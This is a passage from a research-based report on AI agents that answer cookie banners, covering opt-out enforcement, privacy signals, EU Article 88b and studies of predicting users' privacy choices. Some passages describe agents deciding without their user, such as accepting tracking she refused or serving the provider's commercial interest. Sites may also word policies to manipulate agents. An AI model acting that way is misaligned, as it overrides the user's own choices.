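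In California, refusing may cost the user a discount. Some loyalty schemes require members to let the company sell or share their data. When such a company receives an opt-out signal, it may ask the user to confirm that she wants to leave the scheme. If she doesn't confirm, the company may ignore the signal for that scheme. An agent that answers for her decides whether she keeps the discount, so it should ask her first.

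Some users would have agreed if asked. Maria might be happy to let a small local shop count its visitors. The advertising industry also argues that tracking pays for free journalism. Schrems disputes this because tracking lets advertisers find a quality newspaper's readers on cheaper sites. Either way, it is the reader's choice whether to support a publisher.

The provider may also have its own reasons for refusing. A company that sells advertising could benefit if its agent refused competitors' trackers at millions of sites. Maria would lose little privacy, but the refusals made in her name would serve the provider's interests.

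Schrems suggested distinguishing one-off visits from regular ones, which would reduce these drawbacks. Someone who visits a site once for an apple strudel recipe probably doesn't want to negotiate over privacy, while someone who reads a newspaper every week may want to make a proper choice. An agent could refuse without asking on one-off visits, keep a list of what it refused, and ask its user only about sites they return to.

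### Do websites obey a refusal?

Singh and colleagues found that even a clear refusal failed to stop tracking on more than half the domains they checked. Kancherla and colleagues studied withdrawal of consent on the world's most popular websites, visiting them from within the EU between March and June 2024. They accepted all cookies, looked for a way to withdraw consent, and recorded what changed.

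| Problem | Sites affected |
|---|---|
| Visitor must withdraw by another route, such as browser settings or email | 32 of 158 |
| Withdrawal option takes two or more steps to find | 33 of 158 |
| Advertising or analytics cookies remain after withdrawal | 69 of 120 |
| Site still stores a "yes" after withdrawal | 22 of 136 |

The last row comes from a wider sample of 281 sites that used common consent software. On 101 of those sites, other companies that had learned of the visitor's consent weren't told when she withdrew it.

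These are only possible violations. The researchers used software to classify the cookies, and it may have counted some that a site needs. A cookie can also remain after anyone has stopped using it. The missing notices to other companies are harder to excuse, because without a notice those companies would have no reason to stop.

*Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the GPC signal in 86 per cent of cases.

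Regulators have begun to punish this. In November 2026, the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that it had failed to process opt-out signals and made opting out needlessly difficult, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The retailer Filson paid only $217,987 because it couldn't afford a multi-million dollar fine, but it must stop selling data collected from Californians' devices to advertising technology companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies.

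Polaris is the most troubling case for an agent. Its privacy panel told visitors to click "Decline All", but the regulator once observed that click trigger a Meta tracker that shared the visitor's data. De La Torre reports a fine of $910,986 in California. Polaris didn't admit liability there. It also paid $150,000 in Minnesota, in that state's first case under its privacy act, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026). An agent could have clicked "Decline All" and truthfully reported that it had refused, while the tracking continued.

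A refusal may also apply to only one device. California alleged that Disney made people opt out separately on different devices and streaming services, even though it linked those devices to the same person for advertising. Disney settled for $2.75 million in February 2026 without admitting liability. If Maria's agent opts out in a remote browser, she can't assume the opt-out covers her own laptop or television.

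An agent can also block trackers, as Comet's built-in ad blocker did in the shoe test. Blocking works whether or not the site respects refusals, although it can break pages. But it can't stop the shop from passing on the name and address Maria gave with her order, so she depends on the shop obeying the law to protect those details.

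## Do any laws let a preference set once apply on every site?

Maria's agent would have fewer banners to misread if she could set her preferences once and every site had to follow them. California comes close for refusals, since businesses there must obey the Global Privacy Control signal. No EU law requires websites to accept a signal in place of an answer to a cookie banner, though Germany has a voluntary scheme that sites can join. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding EU-wide rule, Article 88b, but the member states have removed it from their version and the European Parliament has yet to decide.

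### How a preference signal works

Suppose Maria refuses advertising trackers in her browser's settings. The browser turns her choice into a short code. Under Do Not Track, the best-known early signal, the browser attached the code "DNT: 1" to every request for a page. When her agent opens the shoe shop's site, the shop's server can read the code before it sends anything back. If the shop has programmed its site to obey the signal, the page arrives without advertising trackers or a question about them. The shop can still show a banner asking for consent to something the signal doesn't cover. If the shop hasn't programmed its site to look for the signal, the signal has no effect.

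A signal would suit agents well because it has no switches to misread or settings to save, which caused many of the failures in Ramesh and colleagues' tests.

A browser sends the Do Not Track signal before the shop has asked for anything. The signal can still express a refusal, because "no advertising trackers" means the same thing whoever is asking. But it works badly for consent, because Maria has to know who wants her data and why. For a signal to carry a valid yes, the shop must first state its request in a form that software can read, and the browser must then reply.

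### Why the early signals failed

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, approved the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. Under P3P, each site was to publish its privacy policy in code, and the browser would compare the policy with the user's settings. Internet Explorer 6 used a short version of these policies to decide which cookies to block.

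Few sites wrote a full P3P policy, and little stopped them from publishing a false one. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in about a third of the 33,000 short policies they collected, and some of these faulty policies got cookies past Internet Explorer's filter. For a time, Google's short policy was just a sentence explaining that it wasn't a P3P policy, and the browser let Google's cookies through.

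With P3P, a browser carried out the user's standing instruction, but it needed each site to write a second privacy policy in code. An AI agent wouldn't have that weakness, because it can read the ordinary policy. Like P3P, though, it can't tell whether the policy is true.

Browsers began to offer a much simpler signal, Do Not Track, in 2011. Advertisers and privacy groups then spent years in a W3C working group without agreeing on what counted as tracking, and no law clearly required sites to obey the signal. In 2012 Microsoft decided to switch it on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertising groups replied that the signal no longer showed what users wanted and that their members could ignore it. The working group closed in 2019, four years before the Berlin court accepted Do Not Track as a valid objection in the LinkedIn case.

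Advanced Data Protection Control (ADPC) was designed to fix the vagueness. The Vienna University of Economics developed it with noyb and other civil society groups (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). The site sends the browser a list of its requests, each with a label and a short text. The browser shows them in its own format, which is the same on every site, and sends back the labels of the requests the user accepted. Maria could agree only to this shop's visitor statistics, and the reply would identify that request. She could use the same channel to withdraw later or to object to direct marketing.

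Vrecar's trial of a standard browser layout gives some reason to think people would cope with such a list. The layout scored 72.25 out of 100 on a common usability scale, slightly above the usual average of 68, but half of the ten participants had a background in computer science.

ADPC lets users give specific consent, but as with Do Not Track, no law requires sites to take part. No major browser has adopted ADPC.

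### Germany's voluntary scheme

Germany has tried to build trust in services that manage people's cookie choices by letting its federal data protection commissioner recognise them. The power comes from section 26 of the TDDDG, Germany's act on data protection in telecommunications and digital services. An ordinance with the details took effect on 1 April 2025.

A recognised service must be easy to use and present a security plan. It may use people's choices only to manage consent. It must have no financial interest in whether users consent, and must be independent of companies that might have one. An independent agent provider might qualify, but Google could hardly do so because it sells advertising.

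The user answers when she first visits each site, after learning who wants access to her device and why, and the service stores the answer and repeats it on later visits. Maria would therefore still have to answer when she first visited a shop she had never heard of. Asking at each site fits the GDPR's requirements for specific and informed consent much better than one rule for the whole web would, but it saves her less effort.

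Websites don't have to work with a recognised service, and a shop that gets more consent from its own banner has little reason to. The scheme covers only consent to storing or reading information on the device, so a stored answer wouldn't determine whether the shop and its partners may use and share the data.

The commissioner recognised the first service, a browser extension called Consenter, in October 2025.

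### What Article 88b would require

Article 88b, which was part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus package, would make the signal binding. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, contains the Commission's wording and the changes that member states were then considering.

The Commission's wording would require websites and apps to let people give consent, refuse it and object to direct marketing through "automated and machine-readable means", and to respect those choices. The Commission would ask European standards bodies to define the format, and a site that followed the published standard would be presumed to comply. Browser makers, except small and medium-sized companies, would have to build in a way for users to send these choices.

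Sites would have to start reading signals two years after the law entered into force, but the big browsers would not have to send them until four years after.

Media companies would be exempt when they provide a media service. The proposal's recitals justify the exemption by citing the importance of independent journalism and the need to protect its economic basis. Maria's agent would therefore still encounter consent banners on newspaper sites, including those that charge readers to refuse tracking.

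The May draft strengthened the article by adding the right to withdraw consent by signal and extending the duty on browsers to operating systems, so that apps would be covered too. It also barred browser and operating system makers from using a person's choices for anything except transmitting them. A new recital called for standards that let people consent to different purposes separately and that stop companies from favouring their own services.

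The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. They supported a legal remedy for consent fatigue and the spread of cookie banners but strongly objected to other parts, above all a narrower definition of personal data.

The companion provision, Article 88a, would have required a way to refuse with a single click. That would have helped the agents that Nitu and colleagues tested, which never reached the hidden "Deny All" button.

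### How the member states removed it

Cyprus held the rotating presidency of the Council, where governments negotiate EU laws, in the first half of 2026. On 8 June the member states' ambassadors discussed the proposed signal and the lack of any assessment of its impact. On 11 June the presidency announced in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that it had deleted the article, citing "insufficiency of evidence on economic and human rights impact" and technical challenges. News reports usually date the removal to 18 June, when the next full text appeared.

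The presidency accepted in the same note that the signal was one of the package's measures to make things simpler for users. Its objection about evidence is reasonable, since the rule would affect almost every commercial website in Europe. But the whole package lacked an impact assessment, and the member states still kept many of the other changes to the GDPR.

Lobbying probably mattered too. PPC Land reported that Google played a central role in it. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, reported that Germany and Google were among those trying to keep the banners, although Germany has its own signal scheme.

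Nineteen consumer groups, digital rights organisations, businesses and academic groups published an open letter on 10 September under the name "Kill the cookie banner". They asked Ireland, which had taken over the presidency, to restore Article 88b, and asked Parliament's negotiators to find a solution among the amendments already tabled. They want signals to be binding for each controller and each purpose, so that a user could accept one newspaper's analytics and refuse everyone else's.

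The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on the package on 7 October, but the cookie rules were no longer the obstacle. According to Rijo, the text they approved two weeks later still omitted both Article 88a and Article 88b.

Parliament could still restore the signal. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. They disagree widely on the package as a whole. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand said she would accept no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla called for a real deregulation agenda. If the position Parliament plans to adopt in February includes Article 88b, the member states will have to negotiate over it. If it doesn't, neither side's text will contain the article, and it will be very hard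 to revive.

Ireland's presidency ends on 31 December, so on the current schedule Lithuania would lead those talks for the member states.

### The dispute over a binding signal

Google asked the Commission to delete Article 88b, warning against tying the law to "a proven-failed architecture" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). The coalition disagrees, saying that the technology has existed since the 2000s and that Europe has lacked only a standard and a law to enforce it.

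California's experience supports the coalition's position. Global Privacy Control works in almost the same way as Do Not Track, but companies there have paid fines for failing to honour opt-out signals. A legal duty doesn't ensure that companies comply, as the audit of Google's own response to the signal showed, but regulators can enforce it. P3P better supports Google's position, because it failed partly through false policies, and a European standard would also depend on sites describing their purposes honestly.

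The larger issue is lost advertising revenue. NewsIreland.EU's *Consumer groups demand cookie pop-ups stop pestering us* (2026) describes a leaked report from March 2026, apparently written by a consultancy for Google. The report predicted that applying a single decision across all websites would cut European advertising revenue by up to €50 billion, or as much as a third, with personalised advertising affected most.

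The estimate comes from an interested party, and it can support either side. noyb's Max Schrems argues that the tracking industry is terrified of people being able to say no. If a third of advertising revenue would disappear once refusing became easy, much of today's consent probably doesn't reflect what people want. But a single choice for the whole web is also imprecise, since someone who refuses everywhere might have accepted tracking by a newspaper she likes. Separate signals for each controller would let her make that exception, though she would have to answer more questions.

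Publishers have the strongest case for special treatment, because many of them rely on advertising and can offer readers something in return for consent. The Commission's exemption would let them keep asking, which would leave banners on sites that people visit every day. Shortly after the proposal appeared, Osborne Clarke lawyers Schöttle and Calabro doubted in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact* (2025) that it would end banners any time soon.

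Other technology companies objected that the signal would be an extra burden. In May, the software trade group BSA published a joint industry statement that listed "mandating centralized consent" among changes that would create complexity.

Browser makers are divided over privacy signals. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offer Global Privacy Control, while Google makes the most widely used browser and earns most of its money from advertising. A binding signal would give browser makers considerable power over other companies' access to data. A browser maker could, for example, describe its own trackers in friendly terms and rival advertisers' trackers in alarming ones. The May draft's recital on standards targeted this kind of self-preference.

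Consumer groups dislike most of the Digital Omnibus, but in a letter they call Article 88b the only simplification in it that would benefit people. One signatory, the Norwegian company Kobler, sells advertising matched to the content of a page, so it would gain if tracking became harder.

### Could an AI agent send the signal?

An AI agent could probably send the signal. The Commission's recitals mention browser settings and the EU's planned digital identity wallet as ways to send one, along with "any other adequate means", which would cover an agent that passes on Maria's settings. Sites would have to read signals two years before browsers had to send them, and during that time agents and browser extensions might be the main senders.

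Some agent providers would also have to offer the feature. The proposal defines a browser as the EU's Digital Markets Act does, as software that lets people access and interact with web content, including browsers embedded in other software. Perplexity's Comet clearly qualifies. An agent that runs a browser on its provider's servers might also qualify, though a small enough provider would be exempt.

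Article 88b protects the "data subjects' choices", so the agent can send Maria's own choices but gains no authority to make them for her.

Article 88b also doesn't settle what happens if the agent contradicts the signal. Suppose Maria's browser sends a newspaper a refusal of advertising. The newspaper is exempt, so it shows a banner anyway, and her agent clicks "Accept all" to reach the article. The newspaper now has two conflicting answers from Maria. Following the refusal would be safer, because she set it herself and conflicting answers are hard to call unambiguous consent.

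### Would one general yes be enough?

Under Article 88b, a site must accept a refusal sent by signal without further conditions, but consent sent by signal counts only if it meets the GDPR's conditions for consent. Maria's rule "accept analytics" would therefore still have its main weakness, which is that she doesn't know which shops will rely on it.

A technical standard wouldn't remove the problem either. A shop that followed the standard would be presumed to have a lawful interface for receiving signals, but that presumption wouldn't prove that Maria knew who was asking.

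An exchange like ADPC's could give Maria that knowledge. The shop would send her agent its name, its purposes and the lifetime of its cookies. The agent would refuse whatever her rule excludes, ask her to confirm anything else, and repeat her answer on later visits. Maria would set her refusals once for the whole web, but she would still have to give each consent at least once on every site where she wanted it to apply.

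The member states' text would instead reduce the number of consent questions. Sites could count their visitors without consent, within limits. The May draft, for instance, allowed this only for anonymous totals that the site doesn't share or combine with data from elsewhere. On those terms, the shoe shop wouldn't need to ask Maria or her agent about basic statistics, but it could count her visit even if she had told her agent to refuse all analytics.

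### Who would choose the defaults?

Article 88b doesn't specify what a browser or agent should send for a user who has never opened the settings. The browser or agent couldn't send a yes, because a default yes, like a pre-ticked box, isn't valid consent.

A refusal set by default is legally harmless but might not achieve much. A site could argue, as advertisers did when Microsoft switched on Do Not Track by default, that the user hasn't made a choice, so it may still show its banner. A refusal that Maria had selected herself would be much harder to disregard.

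The obvious solution is to make each user choose when she first opens the browser or agent. This would give whoever designs that screen great influence, because the order of the buttons and the wording of the options would affect her answer for every site. A misleading set-up screen could therefore distort thousands of decisions, rather than just one as a misleading cookie banner does.

Standards could set the layout and wording of that screen, but the May draft's other safeguard would bar only browser and operating system makers from using people's choices for anything beyond sending the signal. If a provider's agent didn't count as a browser, only the GDPR's general rules would limit the provider's use of Maria's privacy settings to build a profile of her.

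## How can an agent work out what its user would choose?

A set-up screen can record Maria's answers only to the questions on it. When a banner covers anything else, her agent has to ask her, refuse, or predict what she would choose. A prediction isn't consent under the GDPR, but it can help the agent judge which refusals she might regret and which questions are worth interrupting her for.

To predict Maria's choice, the agent can question her in advance, place her in a group of similar users, study her past choices, or judge whether a request fits its setting. Researchers have tested versions of all these methods on phone permissions, smart-home devices and conversations, but not on cookie banners, so their accuracy figures are only a rough guide to her case.

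### Asking at setup

*Papaya Privacy* (Kripa, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, describes a browser extension called Agent Papaya. The user chooses one of four settings: accept all cookies, reject all, accept only marketing cookies, or accept only performance cookies. A language model then finds the matching buttons on each cookie banner.

Of the extension's users, 95.6 per cent chose to reject everything. Kripa contrasts this with an industry study in which only 5.3 per cent of people clicked "Reject" on banners. The gap probably exaggerates how much people's choices change when refusing becomes easy, because people who install a privacy extension are likely to dislike tracking more than most.

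Choosing among four settings is quick, but none lets Maria allow newspapers to recommend articles while refusing everyone else. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, instead asked 307 smartphone users in the UK and the US to describe in their own words how they felt about sharing personal information, what they considered sensitive, when they would trade privacy for convenience, and whom they trusted. This typically took about eight minutes. The participants then decided whether well-known apps could use their camera, location and other phone features. A language model made the same decisions from each person's statement, the app's name and any details of the situation.

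Across 14,682 decisions, GPT-4o agreed with the user 66.5 per cent of the time without the statement and 70.4 per cent with it. Mistral Medium 3's agreement rose from 67.4 to 69.9 per cent. Eight minutes of questions therefore raised agreement by at most about four percentage points.

Agreement rose by far more than that for some users, by up to 55 points, and fell by as much as 33 points for others. The statement helped most when someone held a simple, strong view, such as granting every permission to get an app's full functionality. It lowered agreement when people described themselves as relaxed about privacy but refused most requests, or the reverse. This mismatch is the typical error when users are asked about their preferences at setup, and a better model can't easily fix it.

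Some of the disagreements may have been the users' own mistakes. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants decisions where the model had differed from them, along with its reasons, and in 49 per cent of cases the participants said they agreed with the model after all. They did so more often when it had been stricter than they were. But the researchers can't tell whether the model's reasons were correct or merely persuasive, and if the model persuaded participants to change their minds, their agreement doesn't show that it can predict what users would choose on their own.

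### Assigning a privacy profile

A profile requires less effort from the user. The agent asks a few general questions, or uses facts such as her age, and places her in a group. It then answers requests as people in that group usually would.

Before language models, researchers used this approach for phone permissions. They grouped people who had chosen similar settings, worked out which group a new user resembled, and recommended that group's settings. Groschupp and colleagues cite the personalised privacy assistants that Liu and colleagues built this way, as well as work by Wijesekera and colleagues, who predicted people's decisions much better once they included the circumstances of each request. Those systems handled a limited set of permissions, whereas an AI agent keeps encountering requests that nobody listed in advance.

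The usual error with profiles is grouping people too broadly. The best-known grouping comes from the Westin Privacy Index, a set of survey questions about general attitudes to privacy. According to *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025), there is no evidence that the index's categories reliably predict how people react to specific situations.

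*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an agent can predict a person's choices from general facts about them. The study recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 tasks, such as retrieving tax details, and decided which personal data the assistant could share with the tools involved. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never".

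A model given people's age, sex, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, but none of their earlier answers, predicted their answers correctly 66.9 per cent of the time. An assistant that shared everything would have scored higher, because 69.3 per cent of the answers were "always". But it would have blocked none of the requests that people had refused, whereas the model blocked about 69 per cent of them.

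### Learning from past choices

Accuracy improved once Wu and colleagues gave the model a record of each user's earlier answers. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, used those answers as examples. They combined it with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which finds people who have answered alike and uses their answers to predict the missing ones. If people who agree with Maria about everything else refuse to share their tax number, she probably would too.

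Accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent with answers from one to four earlier tasks. With the full history, it reached 85.1 per cent, but the model still approved 15 per cent of the requests that people had refused. On the quarter of requests where the model was most confident, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time.

These figures cover only the answers "always" and "never", which together made up less than half of all answers. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to check with them next time. The model was therefore predicting only the choices people were willing to make permanent.

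It was also least accurate about payment details, where mistakes matter most, predicting only 59 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with all of those about hobbies. For one user, whose answers varied widely between areas of life, it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *CIDER*. They showed 169 people situations in which someone was about to share information that social norms usually protect, such as a sports coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each situation came in nine versions, from vague and anonymous to detailed and named, and participants marked each version as acceptable or not. They accepted almost exactly half of the versions, so a model couldn't score well by always giving the same answer.

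GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 72.5 per cent of a person's answers to new situations when it was given their answers to six earlier ones, compared with 61.9 per cent when it had no history. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 72.0 per cent with the same history. Stronger models have appeared since, but no model can infer a preference from six examples that don't reveal it.

An agent handling cookie banners could easily repeat the errors Guo and colleagues describe. When a person had mostly said yes in the past, some models answered yes in a case that was different. Others reduced the history to a crude rule, such as trusting any friend. GPT-5.4 sometimes let professional ethics override a user's permissive record. With the history added, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer wrong acceptances and fewer wrong refusals on every version, while other models often reduced one kind of error but increased the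 other.

### Why past clicks are poor evidence

Maria's past answers to cookie banners partly reflect how those banners were laid out, so an agent that learns from them instead of asking her the questions may misjudge what she would choose. The participants in these experiments answered on forms where yes and no were equally easy to choose, which is often untrue of a cookie banner. Kripa also reports that in the experiment by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, showing detailed choices on a banner's first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points.

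Defaults have a similar effect offline. In a 2013 study that Kripa describes, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that didn't. When offered a swap, shoppers tended to keep the card they already had. An observer would have drawn opposite conclusions about how much they valued privacy, depending on which card they received first.

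Clicking "Accept all" can be weak evidence that a user is happy with advertising trackers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that Maria is happy with them. Suppose also that when a banner hides the reject button, everyone who is happy with trackers clicks "Accept all", and so do 80 per cent of those who aren't. After Maria accepts once, the agent should raise its estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 35 per cent. If it treated ten such clicks as independent evidence, its estimate would rise to 80 per cent, even though the same habit may explain all ten. One of Kripa's interviewees described that habit: "I just blindly accept and move on".

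The agent would learn much more from a refusal on the same banner, because Maria would have had to look for the button. It should also give more weight to her choices on a neutral settings page, and to any corrections she makes to its answers, than to her old clicks.

Even careful answers can be mistaken. In Wu and colleagues' study, people approved about 78 per cent of requests for data they wrongly thought the task needed. An agent that learned from those answers would copy the misunderstanding.

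### Judging whether a data flow fits its context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to describe what Maria is reacting to. It holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which it takes place. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. The theory describes each flow of data by five parts, which differ sharply between two things the shoe shop might do:

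| Part of the flow | Delivering the shoes | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Home address | Pages she viewed |
| Data subject | Maria | Maria |
| Sender | The shop | The shop |
| Recipient | A courier | An advertising company |
| Transmission principle (the purpose or condition) | Only to deliver this order | To target her on other sites |

People's privacy preferences vary with the details of the request. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants chose "always share" for 56 per cent of entertainment requests but 22 per cent of financial ones. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study accepted 74 per cent of the vague, anonymous versions of requests and 29 per cent of the detailed versions that named the person. So if Maria accepts analytics at shoe shops, her agent shouldn't assume she would accept them at a clinic.

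To use the theory, an agent extracts the five parts from the banner and the privacy policy, then compares them with a norm. The typical error is to use society's norm when the user has her own. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) found that when GPT-5 relied on general norms alone, it was poor at identifying what particular people would allow a smart-home assistant to share. GPT-5 did much better when it could see their past decisions.

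A system called ARIEL reasons from precedent. A language model first ranks data types by how sensitive the user seems to find them, recipients by how much she trusts them, and purposes by how relevant and well protected they are. ARIEL then compares each new request with earlier ones that differ from it in at most one part. It approves the request if the user approved a riskier one, and refuses it if she refused a safer one. For example, if she gave a bank her full social security number to open an account, ARIEL would also give it the last few digits. When precedents conflict, ARIEL follows the majority, and if there is a tie or no precedent, it asks the user.

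Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on survey answers from 500 people about smart-home devices and 302 people about student data. For each person, ARIEL had to predict ten answers from 60 earlier ones. They scored approvals by F1, which is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision P is the share of the system's approvals that the user agreed with and recall R is the share of the user's approvals that the system predicted. On the student data, GPT-5 scored 74.4 per cent when it had the same history and could decline to answer, and 84.8 per cent with ARIEL.

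Most of that gain came from leaving out hard cases. ARIEL answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 student-data requests and would have passed the rest to the user. GPT-5 without ARIEL scored 82.0 per cent on those same 1,603 requests, so the precedent rules added less than three points of accuracy. They were mainly useful for identifying requests that the history didn't settle. GPT-5 rarely flagged such cases by itself. When Flemings and colleagues allowed it to answer "undetermined", it did so for only 59 of the 3,020 requests.

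Relying on a user's past decisions can also fail. If housemates appear only once in her history, the model has to guess how far she trusts them. The rankings also stay fixed, although a user might consider her income more sensitive than her social security number when talking to a parent, and less sensitive when talking to a friend. Some people's answers contradict each other, and ARIEL can't detect when a preference has changed. Flemings and colleagues suggest that an agent could occasionally ask the user to confirm a decision it has already inferred.

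They also assumed that nobody had designed the requests to manipulate the agent. A banner that describes advertising as "improving your experience" violates that assumption before the agent starts reasoning.

### When should the agent ask?

Suppose a banner asks separately about eight purposes, and the agent predicts each of Maria's answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent would get all eight right on about 66 per cent of banners (0.95⁸), so about one banner in three would contain at least one answer she wouldn't have given. At the 85.1 per cent accuracy that Wu and colleagues measured, it would get all eight right on only about 28 per cent of banners.

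Real errors probably cluster, because an agent that misjudges Maria's view of advertising is likely to get every advertising purpose wrong. More banners would then be fully correct, but the faulty ones would contain more mistakes.

Asking Maria every time would prevent these errors but bring back the interruptions. Suppose an interruption does her 1 unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does 20, because she can't take back data that advertisers already have. If the chance of error is p, accepting without asking does 20p units of harm on average. The agent should therefore ask whenever 20p is greater than 1, which means whenever its chance of error is above 5 per cent.

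A wrong refusal usually does less harm. If it costs 2, the comparison looks like this:

| Chance that Maria would say yes | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of refusing | Cost of asking | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 0.4 | 1 | Refuse |
| 70% | 6 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 98% | 0.4 | 1.96 | 1 | Accept |

Under these assumptions, the agent should refuse without asking if the chance that the user would agree is below 50 per cent, and accept without asking only if it is above 95 per cent.

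The 98 per cent row needs correcting because even an accurate prediction isn't an act of consent. Benenson, Fischer-Hübner and colleagues give consent as an example of a privacy decision that legally requires a human to act in *Future of Human-Centered Privacy*, the report of a June 2025 research seminar. Where the GDPR requires consent, the agent should ask in that row too. Its predictions are still useful because the agent can skip questions to which Maria would almost certainly say no.

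This assumes the agent knows how likely it is to be wrong. Groschupp and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer. GPT-4o tended to be more confident about requests on which more users agreed. GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such pattern and averaged 97 per cent, so an agent that relied on it would hardly ever ask the user. In Wu and colleagues' study, even the most confident predictions had a total error rate of 5.6 per cent, counting both kinds of error. That is slightly above the threshold in the example.

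The agent can also require more confidence to accept than to refuse. Groschupp and colleagues let GPT-4o allow access only at 100 per cent confidence but refuse it at 50 per cent. It then handled 64 per cent of requests by itself and never allowed anything the user had refused, but 30 per cent of its decisions blocked something the user would have allowed. Such a mistake could stop a phone's camera from working, though Maria might not notice if the agent wrongly blocked an advertising tracker.

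### How the Privacy Guardian Agent would work

Freiberger combines several of these methods in his Privacy Guardian Agent, which would handle a consent request in five steps:

1. The user rates her own knowledge of privacy and her motivation to protect it, and the agent assigns her a profile. An "Unconcerned" user's agent might accept analytics on news sites, while a "Fundamentalist" user's agent would refuse third-party tracking. The agent could refine the profile as she uses it.
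2. A language model reads the site's privacy policy and breaks it down into data flows, following contextual integrity. The agent compares these with her profile, taking into account how sensitive the data is and how urgent her task seems.
3. The agent estimates how reliable its analysis is, for example by checking its answers for consistency, and shows the passages of the policy that support it.
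4. If the policy is unclear or the risk is high, the agent refers the decision to the user and explains what is uncertain and why it matters to her. If even the site's essential data uses look too risky, it suggests another site.
5. The user can later review the agent's reasons for its automatic decisions and override them.

Freiberger hasn't tested this proposal, so nobody knows how often the agent would interrupt its user or how many of its unsupervised answers the user would reject.

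The starting profile looks like the weakest part, because general facts about people helped so little in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The reliability estimate is also incomplete, because it mainly covers how well the agent has read the policy. An agent could be certain that a shop wants to share Maria's purchases with one advertising company and still be wrong about whether she minds. It needs to estimate separately how well it knows her, which ARIEL approximates by checking for a close precedent.

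Freiberger warns that the agent's provider might have interests of its own, and that sites could write policies to mislead the agent. He wants the agent to show its reasoning and resist such manipulation, but doesn't explain how it would do this.

### What would people delegate?

For *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 people about privacy problems that spread across several apps, then designed nine AI agents to help. They showed storyboards of the designs to 116 people in the US and asked them to rank their favourites.

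The three most popular agents all dealt with data that people had already shared, and could act partly or fully on their own. One would check in with its user from time to time and, if her preferences had changed, adjust what she had shared before. Participants trusted AI more than themselves to do this work accurately.

Cleaning up old data is closer to withdrawing consent than to giving it. The result is therefore stronger evidence for an agent that finds and cancels Maria's forgotten consents than for one that accepts new trackers for her. The participants were judging storyboards, though, and might feel differently about an agent that had deleted the wrong photographs.

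People in Wu and colleagues' study were also willing to delegate some sharing. About 83 per cent told the assistant to always share at least one piece of data, and 68 per cent named at least one piece it should never share. In tasks where the assistant asked for data it didn't need, only 74 per cent gave it any permanent permission to share. The drop suggests that people delegate less to an agent once they have seen it make mistakes, though part of the drop may be because there were fewer of these tasks.

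### The profile is personal data too

To predict Maria's choices, the agent needs a record of what she considers private, and that record could reveal more about her than much of the data the agent protects. If she refuses tracking only on sites about diabetes, for example, her refusals suggest that she may have the disease. Benenson and colleagues say that most research on personalised privacy assistants neglects this risk or doesn't deal with it adequately. They also warn that an attacker who took over such an assistant could manipulate its user into disclosing more than she otherwise would.

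The agent's provider may also want the user's data. Kripa points out that if Agent Papaya's users refuse all cookies and websites respect this, the extension could still see their browsing while the trackers couldn't. He describes that exclusive access as the basis for a market in which users sell their data on terms they choose. Even if every user agreed to take part, the company running the extension would profit from their data and so have a reason to steer their choices.

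Freiberger would store and process the profile on the user's device, or remove sensitive details before sending anything elsewhere. This would make it harder for a provider to combine millions of profiles or lose them in a single breach. It would also rule out collaborative filtering in the form Wu and colleagues used, which needs many people's answers in one place.

Models small enough to run on a device also predict users' choices less accurately. In Guo and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B never reached 60 per cent accuracy and Qwen3.5-9B peaked at 65 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. ARIEL's rules may narrow the gap. With Gemma 3 4B, which can also run on a device, they raised the F1 score for approvals on the student data from 63.4 to 80.4 per cent, though again by leaving almost half the requests to the user. An agent on Maria's device might therefore be about as accurate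 as one in the cloud if she is willing to answer more questions.

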